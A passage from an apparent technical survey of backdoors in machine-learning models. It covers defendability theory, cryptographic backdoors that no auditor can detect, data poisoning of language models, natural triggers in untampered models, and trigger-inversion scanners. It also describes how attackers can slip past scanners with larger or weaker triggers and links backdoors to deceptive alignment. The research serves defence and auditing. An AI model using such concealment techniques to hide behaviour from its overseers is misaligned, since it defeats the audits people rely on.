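Real attackers choose their own triggers and can pick a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" that almost never occurs in ordinary text. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input. The theorems that follow do not cover an attacker who can choose the trigger.

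### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*).

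The single-point functions can label any one input 0 or 1, but none of them labels two inputs 1, so their VC dimension is 1. The class of all possible functions on the same 1,024 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,024. In that class, a function's labels on 1,023 inputs give no information about its label on the last.

The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of learning in 1984. In it, a learner sees random inputs labelled by an unknown function from the class. It must return a rule that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with high probability the rule errs on only a small share of new inputs from the same distribution. This must hold for every distribution and every function in the class. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this in time polynomial in n, 1 over the permitted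 error and 1 over the permitted chance of failure.

### A defender with unlimited computing power

Let d be the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The full proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these exceed one half. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, it lies between 98.5% and 99.95%.

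The defender reaches the lower figure by predicting what the original function would have answered. In this example, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on about 200,000 random inputs. A classical method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth uses only these examples to predict the original function's answer on the suspicious input. With m − 1 examples, the method errs on at most a fraction d/m of random inputs, which is 0.5% here.

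A batch of 200,000 inputs has up to a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree, which may make the prediction wrong. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with a few thousand fresh batches and takes a majority vote, since the misleading batches are almost certain to be a minority. If the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the pair. This method wrongly rejects at most 1% of original pairs and misses at most about 2% of backdoored ones.

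This argument works only if the trigger is random, because the 0.5% error rate is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose x* would choose one on which the prediction fails.

No method can do much better, because an attacker can concentrate D on a shattered set of d inputs, with probability ε on each of d − 1 inputs and the rest on the last. The attacker then picks a random labelling as f and flips only the answer on the trigger. Since every labelling belongs to the class, the defender cannot tell from the other answers whether the attacker flipped this one.

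The voting argument comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022), in which the attacker replaces a share η of the training examples to cause an error on one particular test input. The learner splits its n examples into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. With a million examples and η = 0.1%, there are 7,000 parts, and the attacker's 1,000 examples can affect at most 1,000 of them. When some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη.

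The vote count also gives a certificate. If 100 such learners split 80 to 20, replacing 29 training examples could not have changed the outcome. This holds whether or not anyone poisoned the data, so the certificate protects the prediction but can't be used to tell whether the data was tampered with.

For language models, the guarantee in the game requires a very small ε. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a transformer with W weights, L layers and inputs of T tokens is at most of order LW log(TW), and that this bound is nearly tight. The paper analyses a simplified form of attention restricted to the best-matching positions. For a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, LW is about 250 billion. Even without the logarithm, the defender's bound exceeds one half only if the backdoored model differs from the original on fewer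 than one ordinary input in several trillion. A trigger that is a long random password might meet that condition, but one such as the current year would not.

The defence may work better than its proof guarantees. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that VC bounds are weak for neural networks. Because the defence relies on learning, it benefits wherever learning succeeds with fewer examples than the theory requires.

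### What the vote does with an adversarial example

Christiano and colleagues remark that an adversarial example can count as a backdoor trigger, except that its maker searches for a similar input instead of a model with similar outputs. Their game rarely tests whether a defender can tell the two apart, because when the referee hands over the original function, it comes with a random input, and random inputs are almost never adversarial examples.

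An auditor who applied the vote to an adversarial example for an untampered model could get either result. If the retrained models did not share the mistake, they would outvote the suspect model, and the auditor would report a backdoor that nobody had planted. If the mistake carried over to them, as the adversarial phrases of Wallace and colleagues carried over to models the researchers had not used, the auditor would accept the input. The vote measures whether an answer is unusual for a model that otherwise behaves like the suspect model, and both planting a backdoor and ordinary training can produce unusual answers.

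An alternative method in the same paper has this property to a greater degree. Instead of retraining, the defender draws one random function h from the neighbourhood of the suspect function f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) × exp(−m × distance(h, f′)),

where P is a prior distribution over the class and the distance is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspicious input. With a suitable prior, the confidence is at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))), which is worse than the vote only by a logarithmic factor. It may also be cheaper, because a defender could approximate the draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights. Christiano and colleagues hope that this approach might even detect "backdoors" in the original function f. That would help someone who wants a reliable model, but it would not tell them whether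 anyone had tampered with it.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method behind the vote takes exponential time, so it is not usable as it stands. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below 1 over some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the same vote with the efficient learner in place of the slow prediction method.

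The reverse is false, because some classes can be defended but not efficiently learned, though the proof uses an artificial class of 2ⁿ random functions. The proof also assumes that every program can consult a shared source of random answers. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. However, no efficient learner can approximate these functions.

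That defender wins only because the attacker cannot plant a backdoor within the rules. In an extended version, each function also has one input with its own separate output, and the function's description lists that input. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and reject the listed input. Christiano and colleagues have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

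Decision trees provide a more natural case in which defending is at least faster than learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many different bits the tree examines for the suspicious input. If that number is k, a random input reaches the same leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender rejects when

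2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s,

where s is the maximum number of leaves. For a tree of 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, this means rejecting any input for which the tree examines 17 or more bits.

At most a share δ of random inputs reach leaves that rare, so false alarms are uncommon. A backdoor has to use such a leaf. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees, and these inputs can make up at most a share ε of all inputs. When ε is below δ²/s², at least one of the two leaves must be rare. Because the trigger is random, the original tree's leaf usually isn't rare, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be.

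This test needs no retraining and no further inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computes its answer. A clean tree can contain a few deep branches for rare cases, and the test would reject inputs that reach them too.

Rarely used parts are harder to find in other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read, in which f outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and f* also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. The two functions differ on a single input. Written in the obvious way, f* has a component that is almost never active, which reveals the backdoor. But f* can also be written so that every logic gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender would then have to rewrite the formula to see the rare component.

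For general circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation do. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still produces the correct output for every other input but reveals nothing about the output at x*, where the attacker hard-codes the opposite of the original output.

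The proof uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key and the correct answer hardcoded at x*. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the hardcoded answer with the incorrect one is also undetectable, because the correct answer looks random without the full key. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even though the backdoor affects a single input and the defender is given that input.

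The assumption about obfuscation has some support. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, constructs this kind of obfuscation from four established hardness assumptions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that it is still open whether any version can withstand quantum computers. They say all current lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

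Christiano and colleagues study the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system might behave well in training and badly once it notices that training is over. ARC acknowledges that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because a deceptive system's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaved. Retraining might also reproduce the deception that the vote is supposed to expose. The circuit result still allows a defender who has the attacker's full key to win easily. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes that researchers should examine the training data and watch the model during training, when the behaviour first appears.

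### A backdoor that training can install, training can also recover

The attacker in the circuit construction writes the function directly, whereas an attacker who only poisons data has to rely on training to produce it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this reliance on training prevents the attacker from hiding the trigger rule behind a cryptographic problem.

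Kaneko represents the trigger rule as a function V, with V(x) = 1 if x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. For the red square in the CIFAR-10 example, V(x) = 1 when the picture contains the square. The attacker trains on a sample S of inputs labelled according to V. The proof requires that V affect training only through S, so the network's design, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The inputs in S must also come from the same distribution later used to evaluate the backdoor.

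Suppose that the procedure, Train, succeeds. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on input x, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Anyone who has a sample like S can compute h by running the training and trying inputs on the resulting model. The rule h differs from V only where the backdoor misfires, so

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0],

where ε₁ is the largest share of triggers that may fail and ε₀ is the largest share of other inputs that may produce the payload. If 5% of triggers fail, 2% of other inputs set off the backdoor and the two kinds are equally common, h is wrong on 3.5% of inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore itself a learner for V.

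If an attacker installs a backdoor by poisoning the training data, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn an equally accurate copy of the rule that recognises the trigger. If no efficient learner can find that rule from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. For instance, an attacker cannot use labels alone to teach a network to recognise authentication codes that depend on a secret key, because learning to recognise them would break the code.

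Placing the key elsewhere in the model does not help this attacker. If the key is part of the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

The result is compatible with the cryptographic backdoors, which enter the model through rigged random numbers or edited weights. It also does not cover rules that rely on an outside service, training inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key, or the cats-in-hats attack by Khaddaj and colleagues. In that attack, hats appear only on cats during training and on other animals afterwards, so the training distribution differs from the later one.

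The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the defender has labelled examples. If V checks whether a text contains one secret password, a single labelled trigger contains that password, so the defender has little left to reconstruct. The theorem does not show how to obtain that example. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not by itself provide triggers and that an attacker can make them rare. In practice, the defender might get triggers from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, but in either case someone has already noticed the backdoor.

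### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In both versions of the test, the rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, takes the remainder after division by 1,024 and checks whether it is at least 512. In the learnable version, one secret position has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random.

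The attacker fine-tuned each model to write a fixed hostile sentence when the rule was satisfied. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify whether the rule was satisfied. The table gives the attacker's and defender's accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the attack success rate and the share of non-triggers on which the model did not write the sentence.

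| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the learnable rule, the attacker and defender also improved together as the data grew. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the attacker reached 0.58 and the defender 0.57 after 100 triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 after 1,000. The attacker kept the position secret throughout, but this alone did not protect the rule.

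On the hard rule, Llama-3-8B produced the sentence on 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers, so it had learned no rule. Someone who saw only the attack success rate would have inferred a weak backdoor. The models had still memorised much of their training data, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had seen. An attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers could exploit such memorisation, and a defender would then have no general rule to find.

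The test also uses a smaller problem than cryptography would. Kaneko notes that with only 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is the one that gradient-based training faces. Both sides used that kind of training, and the experiment does not show whether a defender with a specialised algorithm could recover the hard rule.

Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks on text, averaging over the four models. The attacker and defender reached 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which does not necessarily make them hard to learn from labelled examples.

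In another experiment, the defender was not given correct labels. The rule required from one to ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose inputs, and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to get within 5% error even after 10,000 examples.

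This experiment comes closer to an auditor's situation, but the defender still had considerable advantages. The defender searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact sentence, which required knowing the payload, and every model in the experiment had a backdoor. The same procedure could also recover a natural pattern from an untampered model. Given enough examples in which the word "nobody" makes the model mistake a correct inference for a contradiction, a learner would recover the rule "contains the word nobody", although no attacker had written it.

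## Trigger-like patterns in models nobody tampered with

The word "nobody" came from one of the early searches for patterns that change the output of clean models. For images, these searches began with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' work on universal perturbations, which also showed that a pattern computed for one network can work on others. A pattern computed for the network VGG-19 changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of pictures, depending on which of five other networks it was tested on. Training the network VGG-F on pictures containing such patterns helped only a little, since a new search still found one that fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to text. Besides phrases that fool classifiers, they found a nonsensical string of six tokens that led a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write explicitly racist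 statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same string worked about as well on a version three times larger.

### A search of 56 downloaded models

Tao and colleagues made the most systematic search for such patterns. Their definition of a backdoor requires that a person still classify the altered input as before. No program can check that directly, so they replaced it with a limit on how much the input may change. They then looked for a transformation g that minimises

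average of L(f(g(x)), y) + λk × (distance(g(x), x) / β)ᵇ.

L is small when the model f gives the target label y, and λ and k set the weight of the second term. Because b is greater than 1, that term rises steeply as the change approaches and passes the limit β. For a patch, the distance is the number of pixels g replaces. For a colour filter, it is the change in the features a separate network computes from the picture.

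Researchers took 20 published kinds of planted backdoor, eleven for images and nine for text, and looked for patterns of the same forms in models nobody had tampered with. In tests on models with planted backdoors, the search could recover working triggers, although for two kinds the recovered pattern did not look much like the planted one.

The researchers then searched 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs, all downloaded from public collections. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three earlier scanners designed to find planted backdoors found 24, 53 and 65, all of which were patches. The total depends on how many labels and kinds of pattern the researchers tried, so it is not an estimate of how many natural backdoors a typical model has.

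The table gives the success rates of natural patterns in 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each pattern had to work on pictures of any class, and each model's rate is the highest among the five or six target labels tried.

| Kind of trigger | What it does to the picture | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers one spot with a fixed pattern | 88% | 76–96% |
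| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose place and look vary by picture | 84% | 59–98% |
| Input-aware | Adds a shape computed for each picture | 58% | 37–82% |
| Composite | Replaces half with part of another picture | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 32% | 19–46% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise that encodes a string | 96% | 73–99.6% |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint second image | 86% | 61–99.9% |
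| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 80% | 60–92% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 69% | 39–86% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 68% | 30–94% |
| DFST | Applies a sunrise colour style | 90% | 74–98% |

Ten of the eleven kinds have a natural counterpart. The exception is WaNet, and Tao and colleagues suggest that its particular distortions do not occur in real pictures. The result for composite triggers is less impressive, because replacing half of a picture with part of an aeroplane can be expected to change a classifier's answer, and a person might also hesitate over what the picture shows.

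For all 14 text classifiers, the researchers found patterns of at most ten words that succeeded more than 80% of the time. In one case, the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of about 90% of test reviews from positive to negative. These searches inserted words, so they provide little evidence about planted triggers that rewrite a sentence's grammar or style.

Natural patterns can take forms that attackers haven't used. Tao and colleagues also altered the frequencies that make up a picture, which none of the 20 kinds of planted backdoor does. They found a pattern of this type that worked on 89.4% of inputs on average across 20 models.

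### Size and strength

A natural pattern can closely resemble a planted one. In one pair of patches, the planted patch covers about 48 by 48 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture, or 4.6% of it. The natural patch, in an ordinary downloaded VGG16 network, covers about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9%, and sends 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures to its target label. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are smaller and therefore harder for people to notice.

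Their method partly guarantees that result, because they counted a natural pattern only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger. They also tried to keep the natural patch small during the search, whereas an attacker can plant a patch of any size that seems inconspicuous. A fairer comparison would run the same search on clean and backdoored models and compare the smallest working patch in each.

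A strong trigger can arise without tampering. In three of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, a natural patch succeeded on more than 95% of pictures, and faint "invisible" noise did so in 16 of the 20. An auditor who took 95% success as proof of a planted backdoor would therefore wrongly accuse many honest developers. Natural patterns do cause false alarms in trials of scanners.

These findings refute the idea that a working trigger proves tampering, but they don't show that planted and natural triggers are equally small or equally strong on average. The strength of the evidence from a trigger with given properties depends on the ratio

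Pr[the search finds such a trigger | backdoored model] / Pr[the search finds such a trigger | clean model].

Natural backdoors show that a search can find triggers in clean models, but it could still find them far more often in backdoored ones. Suppose a search found a patch above some cut-off in 90% of backdoored models and 15% of clean ones. A test based on that cut-off would have a distinguishing advantage of 0.75, the difference between the two rates, which is useful even though the test would wrongly accuse some developers. The study by Tao and colleagues does not provide the rate for backdoored models, because it did not apply the same search to a comparable collection of them.

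### Where natural patterns come from

Tao and colleagues considered three possible causes of these patterns: the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. They built patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five others. Most of the patterns succeeded on more than 70% of pictures, compared with 10% by chance. Patterns built for one family of designs generally worked better within that family than outside it. Most training settings made little difference, but using fewer examples in each training step cut success rates by around 20%.

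They conclude that the data is the main cause, because different networks learn the same superficial features from it. That is plausible, but the transfer test does not isolate the effect of the data, since all eight networks were trained on the same dataset.

The evidence for text is more direct. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each label in the data for judging whether one sentence follows from another. "Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Other strongly associated words worked as triggers without any search. Adding "no" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy to 2.26% on pairs where it does follow from the first. But word associations explained much less in question answering, where triggers built from strongly associated words did little better than inserting the target answer alone.

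*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also attributes natural patterns to shortcuts in the data, such as a model always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The report warns that these patterns make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. One reason is that data poisoning also works through a shortcut in the data. A model learns the red square on relabelled pictures as it would any other regularity. The planted shortcut may be more consistent than an accidental one, but this is a difference of degree, and the attacker can control it.

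### Natural and planted triggers in models of code

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, compared the two kinds of trigger in language models for code. They fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, for four tasks: detecting defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it. They tried twelve target outputs across the tasks on each model, and the four summarising targets on two larger models, StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which made 44 cases. In each case, they used EliBadCode, a trigger-inversion program, to search for variable or function names that pushed the model towards the target.

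On defect detection, the natural triggers succeeded on an average of 68% of inputs for UniXcoder, 38% for CodeBERT and 6% for CodeT5. For comparison, the researchers planted backdoors with two published attacks, BadCode and CodePoisoner, whose triggers were the strings "rb" and "testo_init". Those triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all three models.

Most of the natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found were weak, although they describe such backdoors as prevalent. Of the 38 cases measured by attack success rate, only three exceeded 50%, and 30 were below 10%. Tao and colleagues' definition requires a trigger to work on most inputs, so it would exclude nearly all of these cases. In the other six cases, which concerned code search, a trigger placed a piece of code about 27% of the way down the results on average, compared with 47% to 50% after the researchers had trained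 the models to unlearn the patterns.

Some of these patterns may not be weaknesses. For searches containing the word "file", EliBadCode produced the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" as a trigger. The word "filename" was unusually common in code whose description contained "file", with an association 6.5 standard deviations above the average for all words. Removing it from the trigger moved the code from 31% to 41% of the way down the results. But a search for "file" should favour code that mentions a filename. One trigger for making a summary contain "write" ended in "Write_Write_Write", which a person might also take as a sign that the function writes something.

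Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a natural backdoor can't always be clearly distinguished from a legitimate clue. They see the risk as a model relying disproportionately on a feature. In their results, the five most biased words worked only slightly better than random ones when used without the rest of a trigger, which suggests that word associations only partly explain why the triggers work.

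They also argue that natural backdoors differ from universal perturbations because they come from features of the training data, whereas an attacker creates a perturbation by optimisation. An auditor would struggle to apply that distinction. EliBadCode also finds names by optimisation, and one of them, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", makes CodeBERT accept a defective piece of code. "Choice" does not occur in the dataset for that task, and "Token" occurs in only two of its samples.

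The two kinds of trigger differed most clearly inside the model. The researchers used 1,000 pieces of code to measure how far each kind moved CodeBERT's internal representation at each of its twelve layers. They tested planted triggers on a backdoored copy of the model and natural triggers on a clean one.

| Layer | Average shift from planted triggers | Average shift from natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
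| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 5.79 | 1.98 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

Through layer 7, planted triggers moved the representation less than natural ones, possibly because the planted strings were short and the natural triggers were multi-word names. At layer 8, the shift from planted triggers grew about sixfold, while the shift from natural triggers barely changed. In the deeper layers, inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters, while inputs with natural triggers remained mixed with ordinary code.

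Tao and colleagues had found a similar contrast in image models using STRIP, a method for catching inputs that contain a trigger. STRIP overlays a suspicious picture on many ordinary ones and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. A planted trigger tends to dominate the mixture, so the answer stays the same. They set STRIP to reject 1% of clean pictures and tested it on natural patches that worked on any class. STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the patches in only three of 20 models. They suggest that natural patterns use ordinary features, which blend into those of the other pictures.

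This failure is a problem for someone who wants to block every harmful input. It would help an auditor who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model, because a detector that reacts only to planted triggers would not lead the auditor to accuse honest developers. However, Tao and colleagues relied on earlier work as evidence that STRIP detects planted triggers, so they did not compare planted and natural triggers of the same size and strength.

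### Whether a weak planted trigger would look natural

Chen and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation. Their planted triggers almost always worked, while CodeBERT's natural triggers worked on only 37.7% of inputs on average. The difference in the deeper layers could therefore reflect how often a trigger succeeds more than whether it was planted.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a natural trigger moved the representation as far as a planted one whenever it succeeded, and did not move it at all when it failed. The average shift at layer 12 would then be

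7.82 × 0.377 ≈ 2.9,

and the measured shift was 2.82. At layer 8 the same calculation gives about 2.5, compared with a measured 1.94. Failed triggers must move the representation somewhat, so the calculation doesn't show that the two kinds have the same internal effect. It does show that their different success rates could account for most of the gap.

Attackers can plant weaker triggers. Kaneko's attacker, for example, got much weaker backdoors by using fewer triggers in the training data. An attacker might also train a model to keep its representations of triggered inputs close to those of ordinary ones. This would make the backdoor less reliable, but some attackers could accept that. Someone trying to get a defective program past an automated checker could submit several versions and would need only one to succeed.

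Chen and colleagues tested only two planting methods, both strong, and measured internal shifts in only one model. To find out whether the difference holds for weaker attacks, researchers would need to plant triggers with a range of success rates and compare each with natural triggers that succeed equally often. Even a test that could tell these apart would not catch every attacker, because someone who needs only a moderately reliable trigger may not need to plant one. UniXcoder already had a natural trigger that worked on 74% of inputs.

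## Trials of scanners that search for triggers

A scanner that searches a model for triggers can find natural patterns as well as planted ones, so it needs a rule for deciding which patterns are evidence of tampering. Later trials have often used two scanners from 2019, Neural Cleanse and ABS, as baselines.

### From a recovered pattern to a verdict

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

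x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the picture, and where m is 0 the picture stays as it was. For each class y, the scanner searches for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(f(x′), y) + λ|m|,

where |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels covered. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of clean pictures end up in class y. This takes white-box access and a set of correctly labelled pictures.

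The search gives one small pattern per class, and a backdoor should make one of them unusually small. The scanner divides each pattern's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a class if the result, called the anomaly index, exceeds 2 and the pattern is smaller than the median. Suppose the patterns for ten classes cover 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 69 and the median distance is 6.5, so the smallest pattern has an index of 57/9.6, or about 5.9. If that pattern had covered 55 pixels, its index would have been about 1.5 and the scanner would not have flagged it.

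The scanner compares each class with the model's other classes, so the auditor doesn't need a clean model for reference. But an alarm then shows only that one class is easier to reach than the others. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, each class of a clean model would have about a 2.3% chance of being flagged for an unusually small pattern. A clean model with ten classes would then set off a false alarm about one time in five.

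In the first trial, six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces all had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. However, six clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms.

The recovered patterns made the models assign the target class to more than 97.5% of pictures, though some looked little like the planted triggers. The scanner correctly identified one face recogniser as backdoored without finding the attacker's trigger. The planted trigger was a square of about 3,500 pixels in the bottom right corner, while the recovered pattern covered about 311 pixels elsewhere.

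ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, looks inside the network first. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, reasoned that training on a trigger usually leaves at least one neuron that responds to it and pushes the model towards the target class. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary picture through the model and record every neuron's activation.
2. Vary one neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and record how the score of each class changes.
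3. Select neurons that raise one class far above all others, whichever picture the scan started from.
4. Search for an input pattern that drives a selected neuron to the required activation.
5. Flag the model if the pattern sends pictures of the other classes to the same class.

In their illustration, a neuron's activation is 20 on a normal picture, and raising it to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. Raising the activation of a neuron that detects a genuine feature of cars might have the same effect. The fourth step should eliminate such a neuron, because an input can rarely raise its activation that far without also changing the neurons that work with it.

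ABS needs only one picture per class, and in most settings it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in a collection of 177. It assumes that the trigger works on pictures of any class and that a single neuron can set off the backdoor.

### The assumption that planted triggers are small

Neural Cleanse relies on two inequalities. If a trigger T forces class t, then

smallest pattern for t ≤ size of T ≪ smallest pattern for any other class.

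The first holds for any trigger that this kind of search can express, provided the search finds the smallest pattern. The second is an assumption about the attacker and the model's other classes, and either can make it false.

An attacker can evade Neural Cleanse by using a larger trigger. Liu and colleagues planted triggers of different sizes in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected all the triggers that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers have little reason to keep triggers small, because nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins.

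The search can also return natural features of a class instead of a planted trigger. When the trigger was a yellow rectangle with "airplane" as its target, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle from 60% of random starting points and a shape like a wing from the other 40%. For the class "deer", which had no backdoor, it produced something like an antler.

Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier search methods look for a static pattern of limited size, so they miss triggers with no fixed shape, such as a change in a picture's style.

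Natural triggers can be small too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made an ordinary downloaded classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a kind of small sparrow. The patch shows what look like a junco's eyes and beak. Any model that can tell these two birds apart may have such a weakness, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for it. The triggers recovered from five clean CIFAR-10 models averaged 25.8 pixels, compared with 19 for five backdoored ones.

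### False alarms in the TrojAI contest

Natural triggers caused the most trouble in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose final report is by Reese and colleagues. Teams in its series of contests had to sort backdoored models from clean ones. The second round's training set contained 552 of each, with 22 network designs. The models classified synthetic traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. The planted triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or photo filters over the whole picture.

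Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. In clean model 123, for example, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch resembling the symbol on one of them, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A scanner that allowed only small triggers would miss the larger polygons, but when ABS allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of 252 models with polygon triggers and 332 of the 552 clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of only 0.11. It had been nearly perfect on six pairs of models, but it did much worse in this contest, where many classes resembled each other.

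### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and, instead of measuring its size, tests whether it works through the features that normally separate the two classes. It would classify the junco patch as natural because the patch adds junco features to a hummingbird. It would classify a purple polygon that makes a model mistake one sign for another as planted, because the polygon adds something that neither sign normally has.

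Let V be the class that the trigger misdirects and T the class it leads to. EX-RAY chooses a layer late in the network and gives each neuron there a mask value between 0 and 1. It then searches for the smallest mask M that works in both directions:

- Copying the masked neurons' activations from a T picture into a V picture makes the model answer T.
- Copying them from the V picture into the T picture makes it answer V.

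A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the two activations. The search needs both conditions because a picture's classification can change from V to T when the picture gains features of T or loses features of V. When the researchers copied activations in only one direction in a clean model, the mask for the two classes and the mask for a natural trigger shared only one neuron.

EX-RAY computes this mask twice. M₁ separates ordinary V pictures from ordinary T pictures, and M₂ separates V pictures from the same pictures with the trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

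sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)),

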